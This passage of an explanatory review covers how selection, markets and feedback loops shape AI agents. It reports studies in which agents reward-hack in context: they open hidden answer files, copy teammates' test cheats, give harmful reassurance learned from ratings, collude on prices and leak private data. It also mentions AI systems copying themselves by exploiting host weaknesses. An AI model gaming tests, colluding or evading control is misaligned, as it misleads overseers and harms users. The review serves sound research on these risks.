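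Moving users between A and B every day would be the equivalent of context swapping. Any habit formed with B would then add to A's minutes too, and B's initial disadvantage would remain visible. But the switching would irritate people. It would also penalise a version that needs time to learn what each person likes, much as context swapping did on the simulated news site.

Two differences weaken the parallel. The game produced the most cooperation with large populations, whereas Meta compared each new chat model with the current one. YouTube's language-model agents, which propose and test changes to its recommender, strengthen the parallel by adding candidates. A version is also unlikely to win a test by changing users if the change takes longer to appear than the test lasts. Companies that want to measure long-term satisfaction have good reason to run longer tests, but these also give a version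 more time to improve its results by changing users.

### A market that charges for words

Markets can select among AI agents without any engineer choosing the winners. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation with 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 that differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, meaning its balance fell below zero, the researchers replaced it with a new agent whose prompt was rewritten from that of one of the five most profitable survivors. Claude also did the rewriting. It was told to vary the text but was given no information about what the market rewarded.

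In one market, agents paid 500 for a wrong answer and nothing for the text they wrote. In the other, wrong answers were free but agents paid 1 unit for each token. A third condition had no money, and the researchers replaced two agents at random each round. They ran each condition ten times. The agents never learned the rules, had no memory of earlier rounds, and received no feedback.

| First round → last round | Errors cost money | Tokens cost money | No market |
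|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 37% → 94% | 37% → 10% | 38% → 67% |
| Tokens per answer | 312 → 443 | 309 → 160 | 310 → 383 |

The bankruptcy rule explains the pressure on agents in the token market. An agent that writes 309 tokens a round earns 100 and pays 309, so its balance falls from 1,000 to −45 in five rounds. At 160 tokens it loses 60 a round and lasts until the seventeenth. It could last all 25 rounds at 140 tokens, and it breaks even at 100. The average agent was therefore still losing money at the end, which helps explain why about two agents went bankrupt in a typical round.

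Whether an answer was correct did not affect these sums. But Claude is much better at long multiplication when it writes out the steps, and agents that wrote more were right more often in all three conditions (overall correlation 0.82). Selection for short answers therefore removed the working and, with it, the correct answers. The surviving prompts contained instructions such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, every agent left at the end had a prompt descended from the same original.

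In the other market, the average reward for an agent that is right with probability *p* is

100 − 500(1 − p) = 500p − 400

so an agent needs to be right 80% of the time to break even. At the initial 37%, it loses 215 a round, almost the same as in the token market. At 94% it gains 70. Fewer than one agent a round went bankrupt in this market on average.

The condition with no market tested whether rewriting the prompts changed behaviour without selection. It probably did, because accuracy rose by 29 percentage points. Claude's rewritten prompts seem to have encouraged more careful work. The rise wasn't statistically significant with ten runs, but it was half as large as the rise in the market that fined errors. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore compared the final rounds, where accuracy was significantly higher with fines than with no market. Token use was not significantly higher, so they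 don't attribute the longer answers to selection. The collapse in the token market is clearer evidence of selection, which had to overcome any tendency towards careful work.

Pilgrim and colleagues accept that real customers would soon abandon a calculator that was wrong nine times out of ten, but point out that in many areas people can't or don't check the answers. Their market also had no fine for errors, and a large enough one would have changed the result. Going by the final averages, a careful agent writes 283 more tokens than a silent one and is right 84 percentage points more often. If tokens still cost 1 unit each, the careful agent is more profitable once the fine for an error exceeds 283 / 0.84, or about 337. A fine of 100 would leave the silent agent well ahead. A company that pays for computing power and only occasionally loses a customer over a mistake may be closer to the case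 with the lower fine, depending on how many mistakes its customers notice.

Claude did not change during the experiment, and the set-up gave agents no way to plan around the rules. The token market changed which agents could keep going, just as moving the petrol did for Alchian's travellers. The experiment used only one model and one kind of problem, so it shows that this can happen but not how common it is.

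### Competing for an audience

Unlike Pilgrim's agents, the agents in *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) learned from the audience's choices through training. El and Zou had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions. Twenty simulated audience members, all played by GPT-4o-mini, said what they thought of each version and picked one.

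In rejection fine-tuning (RFT), the researchers trained the model to imitate the version that most of the audience preferred. In text feedback (TFB), they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They compared each trained model with the original on new items and had GPT-4o check the messages for five kinds of harm. The table gives the percentage of messages in which GPT-4o found each kind.

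| | Qwen before | Qwen RFT | Qwen TFB | Llama before | Llama RFT | Llama TFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresented products | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Populism in campaigns | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
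| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

Harm increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, under both training methods, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one example, a trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. In another, a post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80 when the article said at least 78.

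Many of the increases are large in relative terms because the starting rates were low. Misrepresentation by Qwen rose by 57% under RFT, or about five more pitches per thousand. Its disinformation on social media nearly tripled under TFB, an increase of three posts per hundred. An increase of that size would matter on a platform with millions of posts, but the great majority of posts passed the check.

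In their abstract, El and Zou pair each gain in competitiveness with an increase in harm, but for sales and elections the two numbers come from different training runs.

| Gain and harm in the abstract | Source of the gain | Source of the harm | Harm in the run that made the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales +6.3%, deceptive marketing +14.0% | Llama RFT | Llama TFB | +5.7% |
| Vote share +4.9%, disinformation +22.3% | Llama TFB | Qwen RFT | +26.2% |
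| Vote share +4.9%, populism +12.5% | Llama TFB | Qwen RFT | +8.5% |
| Engagement +7.5%, disinformation +188.6% | Qwen TFB | Qwen TFB | +188.6% |
| Engagement +7.5%, harmful encouragement +16.3% | Qwen TFB | Qwen TFB | +16.3% |

The mismatch makes the bargain look worse than it was for sales, and slightly better than it was for disinformation in elections. "Sales +6.3%" means that the trained model won 56.3% of its contests with the original, 6.3 points above an even match, not that a shop would sell 6.3% more.

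Harm did not consistently rise with success. Qwen gained less than a tenth of a percentage point in sales under RFT, yet this run had the largest relative rise in misrepresentation. Llama became more popular on social media while its disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53% under TFB, so an audience can reward accuracy, or at least not punish it. Some of the increases in other runs may have come from the training itself, which could weaken a model's tendency to follow the instruction to be truthful. Training on messages picked at random would help separate this effect from that of audience feedback, as the no-market condition did for Pilgrim and colleagues.

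The gain in popularity with simulated audiences also appeared with real people. When El and Zou showed participants pairs of sales pitches, the participants chose the one from Llama trained with TFB in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%).

### Agents that set prices

When sellers let learning algorithms set prices, the algorithms can learn a profitable strategy that hurts customers without any of the sellers agreeing to it. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues reported that simple Q-learning programs in a simulated two-firm market learned to keep prices high and to punish a rival that undercut them. Economists have since argued about whether the programs were colluding or their learning method happened to leave prices high.

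In a cartel, firms keep prices high because each expects the others to retaliate if it cuts its own. High prices alone don't show whether firms are colluding, so Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested for retaliation. They copied a running market, forced one firm in the copy to cut its price for a single period, and compared the rival's next moves in the two markets. Even a firm maximising only its current profit will match about 30–40% of a rival's price cut, so they looked for a stronger response.

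In Calvano and colleagues' game, when one firm cut its price, the Q-learning program running the other responded with a cut 1.3 times as large, and the first firm lost money. Small language models trained by reward learned different pricing strategies depending on the rival they trained against. Against copies of themselves, they learned to ignore the rival and use a fixed markup that kept prices close to the competitive level. Against a rival that copied their last price, they learned to keep prices high. Against one that kept undercutting them, they learned to match its cuts.

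Tran and Yu then paired each high-pricing model with a copy of itself. Those trained against the copying rival earned 1.50 times the competitive profit, but a firm could have profitably cut its price by 10% without any response. Those trained against the cheater earned 1.49 times the competitive profit, and in four of nine training runs they retaliated enough to make such a cut unprofitable. A company that compared the two groups by profit would see almost no difference. Of nine language models that Tran and Yu prompted but did not train, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts, and it reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions.

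*Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026) provides evidence that revising agents' instructions to improve profits can make high prices more stable. Two pricing agents shared a set of instructions, which another language model revised after each round of simulated markets. This is an outer loop, since the results of one version shape the next. After three revisions, prices were steadier and each agent's profit was closer to the level a monopolist would choose for it. The agents behaved similarly in new markets. Their total profit had not changed significantly, however, because prices were already above the competitive level at the start.

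Tian calls this tacit collusion, meaning that firms coordinate through prices without talking. Under Tran and Yu's stricter definition, it would count only if the agents punished undercutting, and we can't tell from prices and profits whether they did. Customers pay too much in either case, but the remedy depends on whether undercutting is punished. A seller with a better algorithm could undercut the rest and keep the gain, unless they punished it for doing so.

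### Whether selection favours selfish AI

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks made a broader claim, that natural selection will tend to make advanced AI systems selfish. Boudry and Friederich summarise his argument in *The Selfish Machine?* before replying to it. The argument starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, some leave more copies than others, and the copies inherit the differences. He argues that AI systems will meet all three, because there are many of them, companies keep and copy some more than others, and new systems resemble old ones. In nature, selection usually produces creatures that put their own survival first. Hendrycks expects competition to push companies and governments into handing decisions to the most effective agents, which he thinks will tend to be deceptive and power-seeking.

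In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry considers this worry better founded than the more common argument that any capable AI will protect itself because it can't reach its goals once switched off. He argues that natural selection is at least a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, and that it works in computers as well as in living things.

Boudry and Friederich object that Lewontin's conditions don't determine which traits will win. Dog breeding meets all three, yet breeders have produced many meek and obedient dogs by stopping aggressive ones from reproducing. The result depends on who does the selecting and what they want. So far, people decide which AI systems to build, copy and release. GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making copies of itself. Boudry and Friederich call such systems domesticated. Domesticated systems can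 still be dangerous, since people also breed fighting dogs and armies may want lethal machines.

Boudry and Friederich extend the argument to markets. Flying became safer while airlines competed, because passengers, regulators and courts punished accidents. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures that contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, despite predictions that competition would erode its standards. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate than aviation or nuclear power, since it has far more uses and engineers understand it less well. But they point out that breeders successfully shaped plants and animals for centuries without knowing about DNA, although they sometimes produced poisonous potatoes.

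The comparison with airlines works only if the people doing the selecting can detect the fault. Plane crashes are widely reported, but the simulated users in the booking experiment couldn't tell that their tickets didn't exist, and in OpenAI's A/B test the appeal of flattery counted in the new model's favour. In Pilgrim's token market, people wrote the rules and controlled all the copying but still bred agents that gave wrong answers, which shows that domestication can produce traits the breeder doesn't want.

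Pilgrim and colleagues' cheap, useless agents did nothing to stay in business, so they are far from the selfish agents Hendrycks describes, although Pilgrim and colleagues compare the two. GPT-4o is a closer real case, because its manner helped keep it in service: OpenAI brought it back after users asked for it. Explaining this doesn't require a wish to survive on the model's part, just as explaining how floppy ears help spaniels multiply doesn't require one on the spaniels' part.

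A capable AI might work out what its makers are selecting for and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish system would have reason to do this, but say the argument then assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. For natural selection to be the cause, systems would have to become slightly more selfish and deceptive over many generations without the designers reacting. The flattering chatbot shows how a trait can build up from a small advantage that nobody notices, but flattery had that advantage in every round because users approved of it. Hendrycks's argument needs a similar reason for companies' metrics to keep favouring self-preservation. Deceiving the testers would give an advantage only to systems that already have something to hide.

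Boudry and Friederich accept that selection could produce what Hendrycks fears in one case, if AI systems began copying themselves without supervision and competing for money and computing power. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry call this an "ecosystem" scenario, as opposed to a "breeder" scenario in which people set the criteria and control reproduction. Boudry replied that they overstate how close the ecosystem scenario is.

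Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that AI systems have already copied themselves in experiments, in one case by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers. They acknowledge that this ability didn't evolve, but say it makes uncontrolled evolution possible. They also think breeding itself is risky, because people can judge a complex system only by how it behaves in tests, which may never trigger a rare but catastrophic failure. Their case for immediate regulation is partly precautionary, since they admit experts disagree about the size of the threat.

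Regulators would need a way to tell when a system is moving from one scenario to the other. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes measurable thresholds and an assessment that covers the whole system around a model. An assessment of the model alone would have missed what happened in Pilgrim's token market, where only the prompts evolved.

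## Loops that run through memory and context without retraining

In Pilgrim's token market, another model rewrote the agents' prompts between generations. An agent can also change while it works, without retraining or a new prompt, because it reads the results of its earlier actions. These results appear in its context, all the text a model receives before it writes its next reply. A program may also store notes about them in a memory and add those notes to the context when they seem relevant. In experiments, agents with fixed weights have learned to cheat this way and have copied cheats from one another.

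### How a model with fixed weights can raise its score

Suppose a shop has a language model write one social media post a day and asks for posts that get replies. Each morning, a program adds the earlier posts and their reply counts to the prompt. A friendly post got 5 replies and a jab at a rival shop got 40. The model writes another jab, which gets 60. The next prompt contains two successful jabs, and the next post may be harsher. If the shop deletes the old posts and counts from the prompt, the model will probably write a friendly post again, because its weights never changed.

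*Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) writes the policy of such a system as

π_θ(· | q, C_t)

where *q* is the task, θ the weights and C_t the context at attempt *t*, which contains the earlier attempts and their rewards. The context grows with every attempt, so the policy can change while θ stays the same. As *Reward Is Enough* (2025) points out, any improvement must then come from the context.

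A model in this position might be responding to the rewards or just copying the examples in its context. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* describes the process as closer to copying. If that is right, showing a model its failures could lead it to repeat them.

In 2024, Pan, Jones and co-authors called the harmful version of this loop in-context reward hacking. They distinguished output refinement, where the model keeps adjusting what it produces, from policy refinement, where it changes how it approaches the task. The shop's posts are an example of output refinement. An assistant that splits a payment in two after the bank refuses it for exceeding a limit would be an example of policy refinement.

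### Cheating learned within a conversation

*Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) let OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, attempt a task repeatedly and reflect on the feedback after each attempt. Reflection raised the share of runs in which the models cheated from just above 0% to as much as 97%. Some of the cheats never appeared in 10,000 attempts without reflection. The more capable models tended to find them sooner and more often.

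Newer models behave similarly. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had agents play ten games of Wordle in a row, with the answer to each in a hidden file that they could open. The agents remembered all their earlier games. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often played several games before they first opened the file, but after that they almost always cheated again. Two other models never cheated in this test.

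Once an agent has found the file, the location is in its context, so cheating again takes one step while solving the puzzle honestly is as hard as before. This is a simpler explanation for the repeated cheating than calling it "addictive", as Roth and colleagues do. In separate tests with single games, the agents cheated more on harder puzzles. Instructions that forbade cheating reduced it but did not end it, and threats to replace an agent that lost made little difference.

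Wrong feedback can also mislead a model that isn't trying to cheat. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed the expected answers of two tests in each of 184 programming problems, so that a correct program would fail both. After each attempt, the model saw one failed test and could revise its program. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four small models all wrote fewer correct programs after revising than at the start. Claude's results kept getting worse over eight turns, although they kept improving when the tests were correct. GPT-5 often undid its wrong changes when a later turn showed it a correct test.

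When the models' revisions were faulty, they had usually reinterpreted the problem and written a program for a different one, rather than targeting the wrong test directly. A human programmer might do the same if the tests seemed trustworthy. The experiment is therefore better evidence that wrong feedback misleads these models than that they are willing to cheat.

Agents can learn a bad habit even from correct feedback if their early tasks are unrepresentative. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) gave agents mathematics problems to solve either with a coding tool, for a penalty of 0.7, or by reasoning without it, for a penalty of 0.2. A correct answer earned 1.2 on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. An agent that can solve an easy problem either way therefore scores 0.5 more by skipping the tool. On a hard problem, using the tool increases the expected reward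 if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than ten percentage points.

The researchers gave the agents rounds of easy problems, added the results to their prompts, and then tested them on hard ones.

| Before → after five rounds | Used the tool on hard problems | Solved hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% → 24.8% | 54.8% → 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained with a bonus for using the tool | 57.3% → 17.2% | 59.2% → 45.2% |
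| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% → 47.1% | 32.5% → 25.5% |

The model trained to use the tool ended up using it least, and solved fewer hard problems than the version without that training. The agents may have copied their own tool-free answers, and the experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of the rewards.

### Agents that change their memory, tools and workflow

Some agents are built to improve themselves between tasks. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, describe such an agent by four parts: its model, its memory, its tools and its workflow, which is the sequence of steps it follows. After each task, a function *f* updates one or more of them:

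θ_next = f(θ, τ, r)

In this formula, θ stands for all four parts, τ for what the agent did and *r* for the feedback. Of the four parts, only a change to the model alters weights. The researchers call updates that lead to unintended harm "misevolution".

Researchers tested two coding agents on requests for harmful code before and after the agents improved themselves on ordinary programming tasks. One agent did this by summarising its past work into a memory of useful strategies, and the other by searching for a better workflow.

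| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Memory added:** refused harmful requests | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| **Memory added:** produced the harmful code | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| **Workflow changed:** refused harmful requests | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| **Workflow changed:** produced the harmful code | 54.4% | 83.1% |

The new workflow had the model write three answers and then combine them or pick the best. This helps with ordinary code, but for a harmful request it favoured the most detailed answer, which was often the most dangerous.

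An agent that stores a flawed tool can repeat the same error each time it uses the tool. Shao and colleagues gave agents a harmless task for which they might write a tool, then a similar task where a flaw in the tool could matter. Averaged over eight models, the agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases, either because the tool was flawed or because they used a sound tool carelessly. These errors can occur without any reward.

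In one example of reward hacking, a customer service agent remembers that refunds earned high ratings and starts offering them to customers who haven't asked. Researchers wrote 40 cases of this kind in sales, service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and ratings. Seven leading models chose a harmful action in 71.8% of cases on average when the history was in memory, and in none when it wasn't. In one medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro told a user with a gunshot wound to take deep breaths, because reassurance had earned good feedback before.

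The researchers wrote those histories themselves, so the cases show how models respond to a misleading memory, not how often one forms. In a longer simulation, an agent built its own memory over 100 rounds of customer service. Its behaviour on ten test requests stayed stable until round 60, then suddenly became much less safe. Shortly before this change, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating.

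This was one simulation with few test requests, but it points to a difference between memory and retraining. A single note in an agent's memory can influence every later request that retrieves it, whereas one generous rating in a log of millions of conversations hardly affects the next model.

### Drift without a reward

Some agents become less safe as their memory grows, even when nothing in it rewards unsafe behaviour. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) give the example of an assistant at a medical practice that answers one diabetic patient with details from another's records. The notes were harmless when the assistant stored them, and nobody approved of the leak.

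Counting such mistakes over time can be misleading. When the researchers ran an assistant on real emails from the energy company Enron, its violations increased as the company neared collapse, but so did those of an assistant with no memory, because the emails had become more sensitive. The researchers therefore gave assistants the same 40 test requests after every 200 interactions and counted only violations that an assistant without memory avoided.

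These violations usually increased as memory grew. In two simulated offices, violations reached roughly 30–50% of test requests with memory systems that searched far into the past. Systems that kept only recent messages mostly stayed between 10% and 20%. The researchers chose requests that had caused trouble in a pilot, so everyday rates would be lower, but randomly chosen requests showed the same upward trend. Reordering the interactions generally did not remove the trend.

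They also tested agents that run commands on a developer's computer, using recent Claude models and GPT-5.4. They filled the agents' memory with up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated, routine conversations. The more of this text the memory held, the more often the agents exposed passwords, and no agent flagged the problem. Shao and colleagues didn't compare their agent's strategies with irrelevant text of the same length, so part of the fall in refusals they measured may also come from the amount of text in memory.

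A stored preference can also affect tasks where it doesn't belong. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) put notes about traits such as thrift or impatience into agents' memory, then checked the settings the agents chose when they used tools for unrelated work. In scenarios the researchers had refined to provoke this fault, all eight models chose worse settings 38–83% of the time, compared with 5–12% with neutral notes.

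### How cheating spreads between agents

When agents share a record of their work, one agent's success can change what the others do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Vaid fixed the design, sample size and predictions for each experiment in advance. The agents got programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. Vaid instructed them not to write code to fit particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Many could also read a file of their teammates' programs, usually with each one labelled accepted or rejected.

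The results below are for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments. They come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed this | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

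Rejecting cheats reduced their spread but did not stop it. The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat also cheated. Most agents still copied a cheat when an automatic label marked it as rejected.

An accepted cheat shows an agent both that cheating is allowed and how to do it. Vaid found that each has some effect by itself. Among agents working alone with no example to copy, 30 of 68 cheated after reading that the system accepts any program that passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 given an empty record and no such statement. In another experiment, showing agents a working cheat without saying who wrote it or whether anyone had accepted it raised cheating from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60. Rejected cheats also spread, partly because they showed agents how to pass a faulty test that no honest program could pass.

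In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours, cheating could spread from one planted cheater. On one problem, 11% of agents cheated in the first round after they could see their neighbours' work, and 30% did three rounds later. Cheating didn't spread on a second problem, where none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

Models also differ in how readily they cheat. One accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw one. But an earlier Claude model copied cheats readily in a different setting. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small open models until they cheated, then gave those models' programs to others as references for new tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 51.5% of its own submissions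 when given three such programs from one of the small models, and in 84.9% when given ten. GPT-5.5 cheated in fewer than 1%. But when its first attempt failed and it could retry with feedback, it went on to cheat in 14.5% of those cases with three references and 24.9% with ten, which a test of first attempts alone would have missed.

Hu and colleagues also worked out when a rare cheat grows as agents pass their work along a chain. Let *x* be the share of cheats among programs that pass the tests. While *x* is small,

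x_next ≈ R · x, with R = k · a / u

where *k* is the number of reference programs each agent reads, *a* is the chance that it cheats after reading exactly one cheat among them, and *u* is its chance of passing when it has read none. The cheat spreads if *R* is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1, much like an infection.

Suppose each agent reads five programs and *a* is 5%. On easy tasks, where agents pass 80% of the time without cheating, *R* is 0.25 / 0.8, or 0.31, and the cheat soon disappears among honest programs. On hard tasks, where they pass 20% of the time, *R* is 1.25. These numbers are invented, but the researchers saw the same pattern. Honest programs diluted the cheats across the full set of tasks, but on hard tasks cheating persisted in several chains after the original cheater had left, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro it sometimes increased as comments justifying the cheat became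 more common and more persuasive.

Agents can also learn from others' failures. Han, Xiong and colleagues had eight agents decide in each round whether to collude. Colluding multiplied an agent's capital by 1.2 if enough others joined and by 0.8 if too few did, while declining left it unchanged. Early successes led more agents to join when two or four colluders were enough, but early failures put them off when six or eight were needed. Training against collusion at first lowered the collusion rate, from 76.8% to as low as 35.7% when four colluders were needed, but the rate rose again as agents saw collusion succeed.

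Cheating also seems to have spread between agents through a message board in a real incident, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. It is unclear how strong the effect was, because agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat.

### What clearing the context removes

Vaid tested whether agents that had seen an accepted cheat would cheat on a new problem whose record was empty. When the new problem came in the same conversation, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if its record had been empty. Most of the effect therefore depended on the agent keeping the earlier conversation.

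Clearing a conversation doesn't remove what the agent has stored elsewhere. A memory file, shared record, tool or workflow can affect every agent that uses it until someone deletes or corrects it. So can a prompt chosen by an outer loop. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes one that an optimiser had stuffed with keywords that a judge model scored highly.

Retraining could put such a habit into the weights, where deleting the memory would no longer remove it. Suppose a company trains its next model on logged conversations in which its service agent offered unrequested refunds and received high ratings. The new model may then offer refunds even with an empty memory. If the training examples include the agent's notes, the model may learn to offer refunds only when it sees similar notes, but if engineers remove the notes to save space, it may learn to offer refunds to everyone.

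This step is an inference from how training works. Vaid calls it an open problem whether an accepted cheat causes lasting misalignment once it enters a shared memory or a training set. The route is practical, since *Honesty to Subterfuge* used in-context reflection to produce highly rewarded outputs for training.

Other evidence supports parts of the process. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that GPT-4o showed some other misaligned behaviours after training on 6,000 coding answers that cheated on tests. Those answers were synthetic, not produced by agents that had learned to cheat in context. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes a habit that passed between real models at OpenAI. A reward model gave higher scores to replies that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so the models trained on those scores mentioned them more. OpenAI then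 used some of their replies to train new models, which picked up the same habit. Although this habit began in training, one that began in an agent's memory could enter the training data in the same way.

Training can also make a model more easily misled by its context. Chen and colleagues trained small models to revise programs, using stored attempts and accurate test results. The models became better programmers, but when the researchers gave them faulty tests, the number of reward-hacking revisions rose from 229 to 855 for one model and from 61 to 196 for another. The training had rewarded the models for acting on feedback that was always right, so they had no practice at handling faulty feedback.

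## Ways to weaken the loop and how well they work

Since clearing an agent's memory can't remove a habit from a model's weights, it is better to stop the loop from reinforcing the habit. Companies can change the reward, the training objective or the tests new versions must pass. Marketplaces and governments can change what a behaviour earns. The evidence is best for changes to the reward, because platforms have tried them on millions of people.

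### Surveys and quality scores in the reward

Users spend less time on a platform when it drops engagement from its ranking. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which draws on a workshop with staff from seven platforms, reports that when some users were given a largely chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over the next three months. Platforms therefore keep engagement in the score and add other signals. One is a quality score, which is the same for every viewer and can be based on, for instance, how likely an item is to be clickbait. Another is the item-level survey, in which platforms ask a few viewers about one item, such as whether it was worth their time, and use a model to predict everyone else's answer.

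In the earlier example, the immigration article beat the puppy photo by 1.45 to 0.75 when comments had a weight of 30. Suppose a survey model predicts a 70% chance that the viewer will call the photo worth their time and a 30% chance for the article. If engineers add this prediction to the score with a weight of 2, the photo wins by 2.15 to 2.05. Any weight above 1.75 puts the photo first, so the engineers still have to decide how much engagement to give up.

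Including quality scores in a ranking can increase use of a platform, but the gain can take months or years to appear, so a short test can favour worse content. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but higher than a comparison group's after three months. Facebook removed some quality terms from its ranking formula for a random group of users. These users were more active by most measures after a month but less active after two years.

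Surveys reveal more about what an individual wants, but few people answer them, so platforms use models to predict the answers. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so its model explained about 4% of the variation. Even weak predictions can help. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts, which reduced views of misinformation by 12%.

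Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports a larger trial. Meta asks randomly chosen viewers of its short videos how well a video matches their interests, and weights the answers to correct for non-response, much as inverse-propensity weighting corrects a log. Meta's earlier rule for identifying videos that matched a viewer's interests was right about 48% of the videos it selected. A model trained on the survey answers raised this to 63%. In an A/B test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and total engagement by 5.2%, while violations of content rules fell by 0.34%. Some of the rise in ratings is to be expected, since the model was trained on surveys of this kind. The small change in violations suggests that matching people's interests does little by itself to remove harmful videos.

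In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta asked people how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. The answers predicted next-day visits better than engagement or two other survey questions did, especially for people who rarely like or share anything. The researchers then raised the scores of videos predicted to get a high answer and lowered the scores of those predicted to get a low one. Over 14 days, reported content fell by 1.4% and "not interested" responses by 2.6%. Sessions per user rose by only 0.03%, with a margin of error of 0.026. The researchers accept that this doesn't establish longer-term value for users. The question is also flawed for this purpose, because someone who feels hooked on the app and wishes they weren't could truthfully answer "very likely".

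Companies have some room to word surveys so that they get the answer they want. Cunningham and colleagues note that a company can try out questions until an innocuous one supports a controversial change. Most published successes also raised retention or engagement, so they don't show how much a company would give up for its users. Stepanov's memo suggests that a change that helped users but reduced engagement would have had trouble launching at Facebook in 2020.

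Independent researchers can test changes that a company might not choose. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to re-rank Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. They assigned 9,386 people to the normal ranking or to one of five alternatives, with changes such as promoting constructive posts or adding reliable news. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, so a less divisive ranking doesn't necessarily reduce the time people spend on a platform.

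Participants reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations, and much of this decline came from the feed that added news. Promoting constructive posts and demoting toxic ones reduced polarisation about as much as adding news did (0.042 against 0.044 standard deviations), without a significant loss in experience. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and it filtered posts that each platform's ranking had already chosen. If a platform adopted such a ranking for all its users, people might also change what they post, which could make the effect larger.

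Small changes to a ranking can have large side effects. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a campaign that altered at most one in 400 of the videos recommended to the users it targeted. During the campaign week, these users' total use rose by about 2% and their night-time use by nearly 15%. A company that checked only whether people watched the promoted videos would have missed the increase in night-time use.

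Chatbots have almost no equivalent of a quality score. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose an optional mode that developers would train and judge on users' long-term well-being, using measures such as regret and progress towards goals. Users could choose whether the chatbot should carry out requests, think a problem through with them or challenge them. But if someone regrets a decision three months and several hundred replies later, engineers can't easily tell which reply to penalise. The proposal is untested, and an optional mode might reach few people. In a Meta document that Cunningham and colleagues cite, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default.

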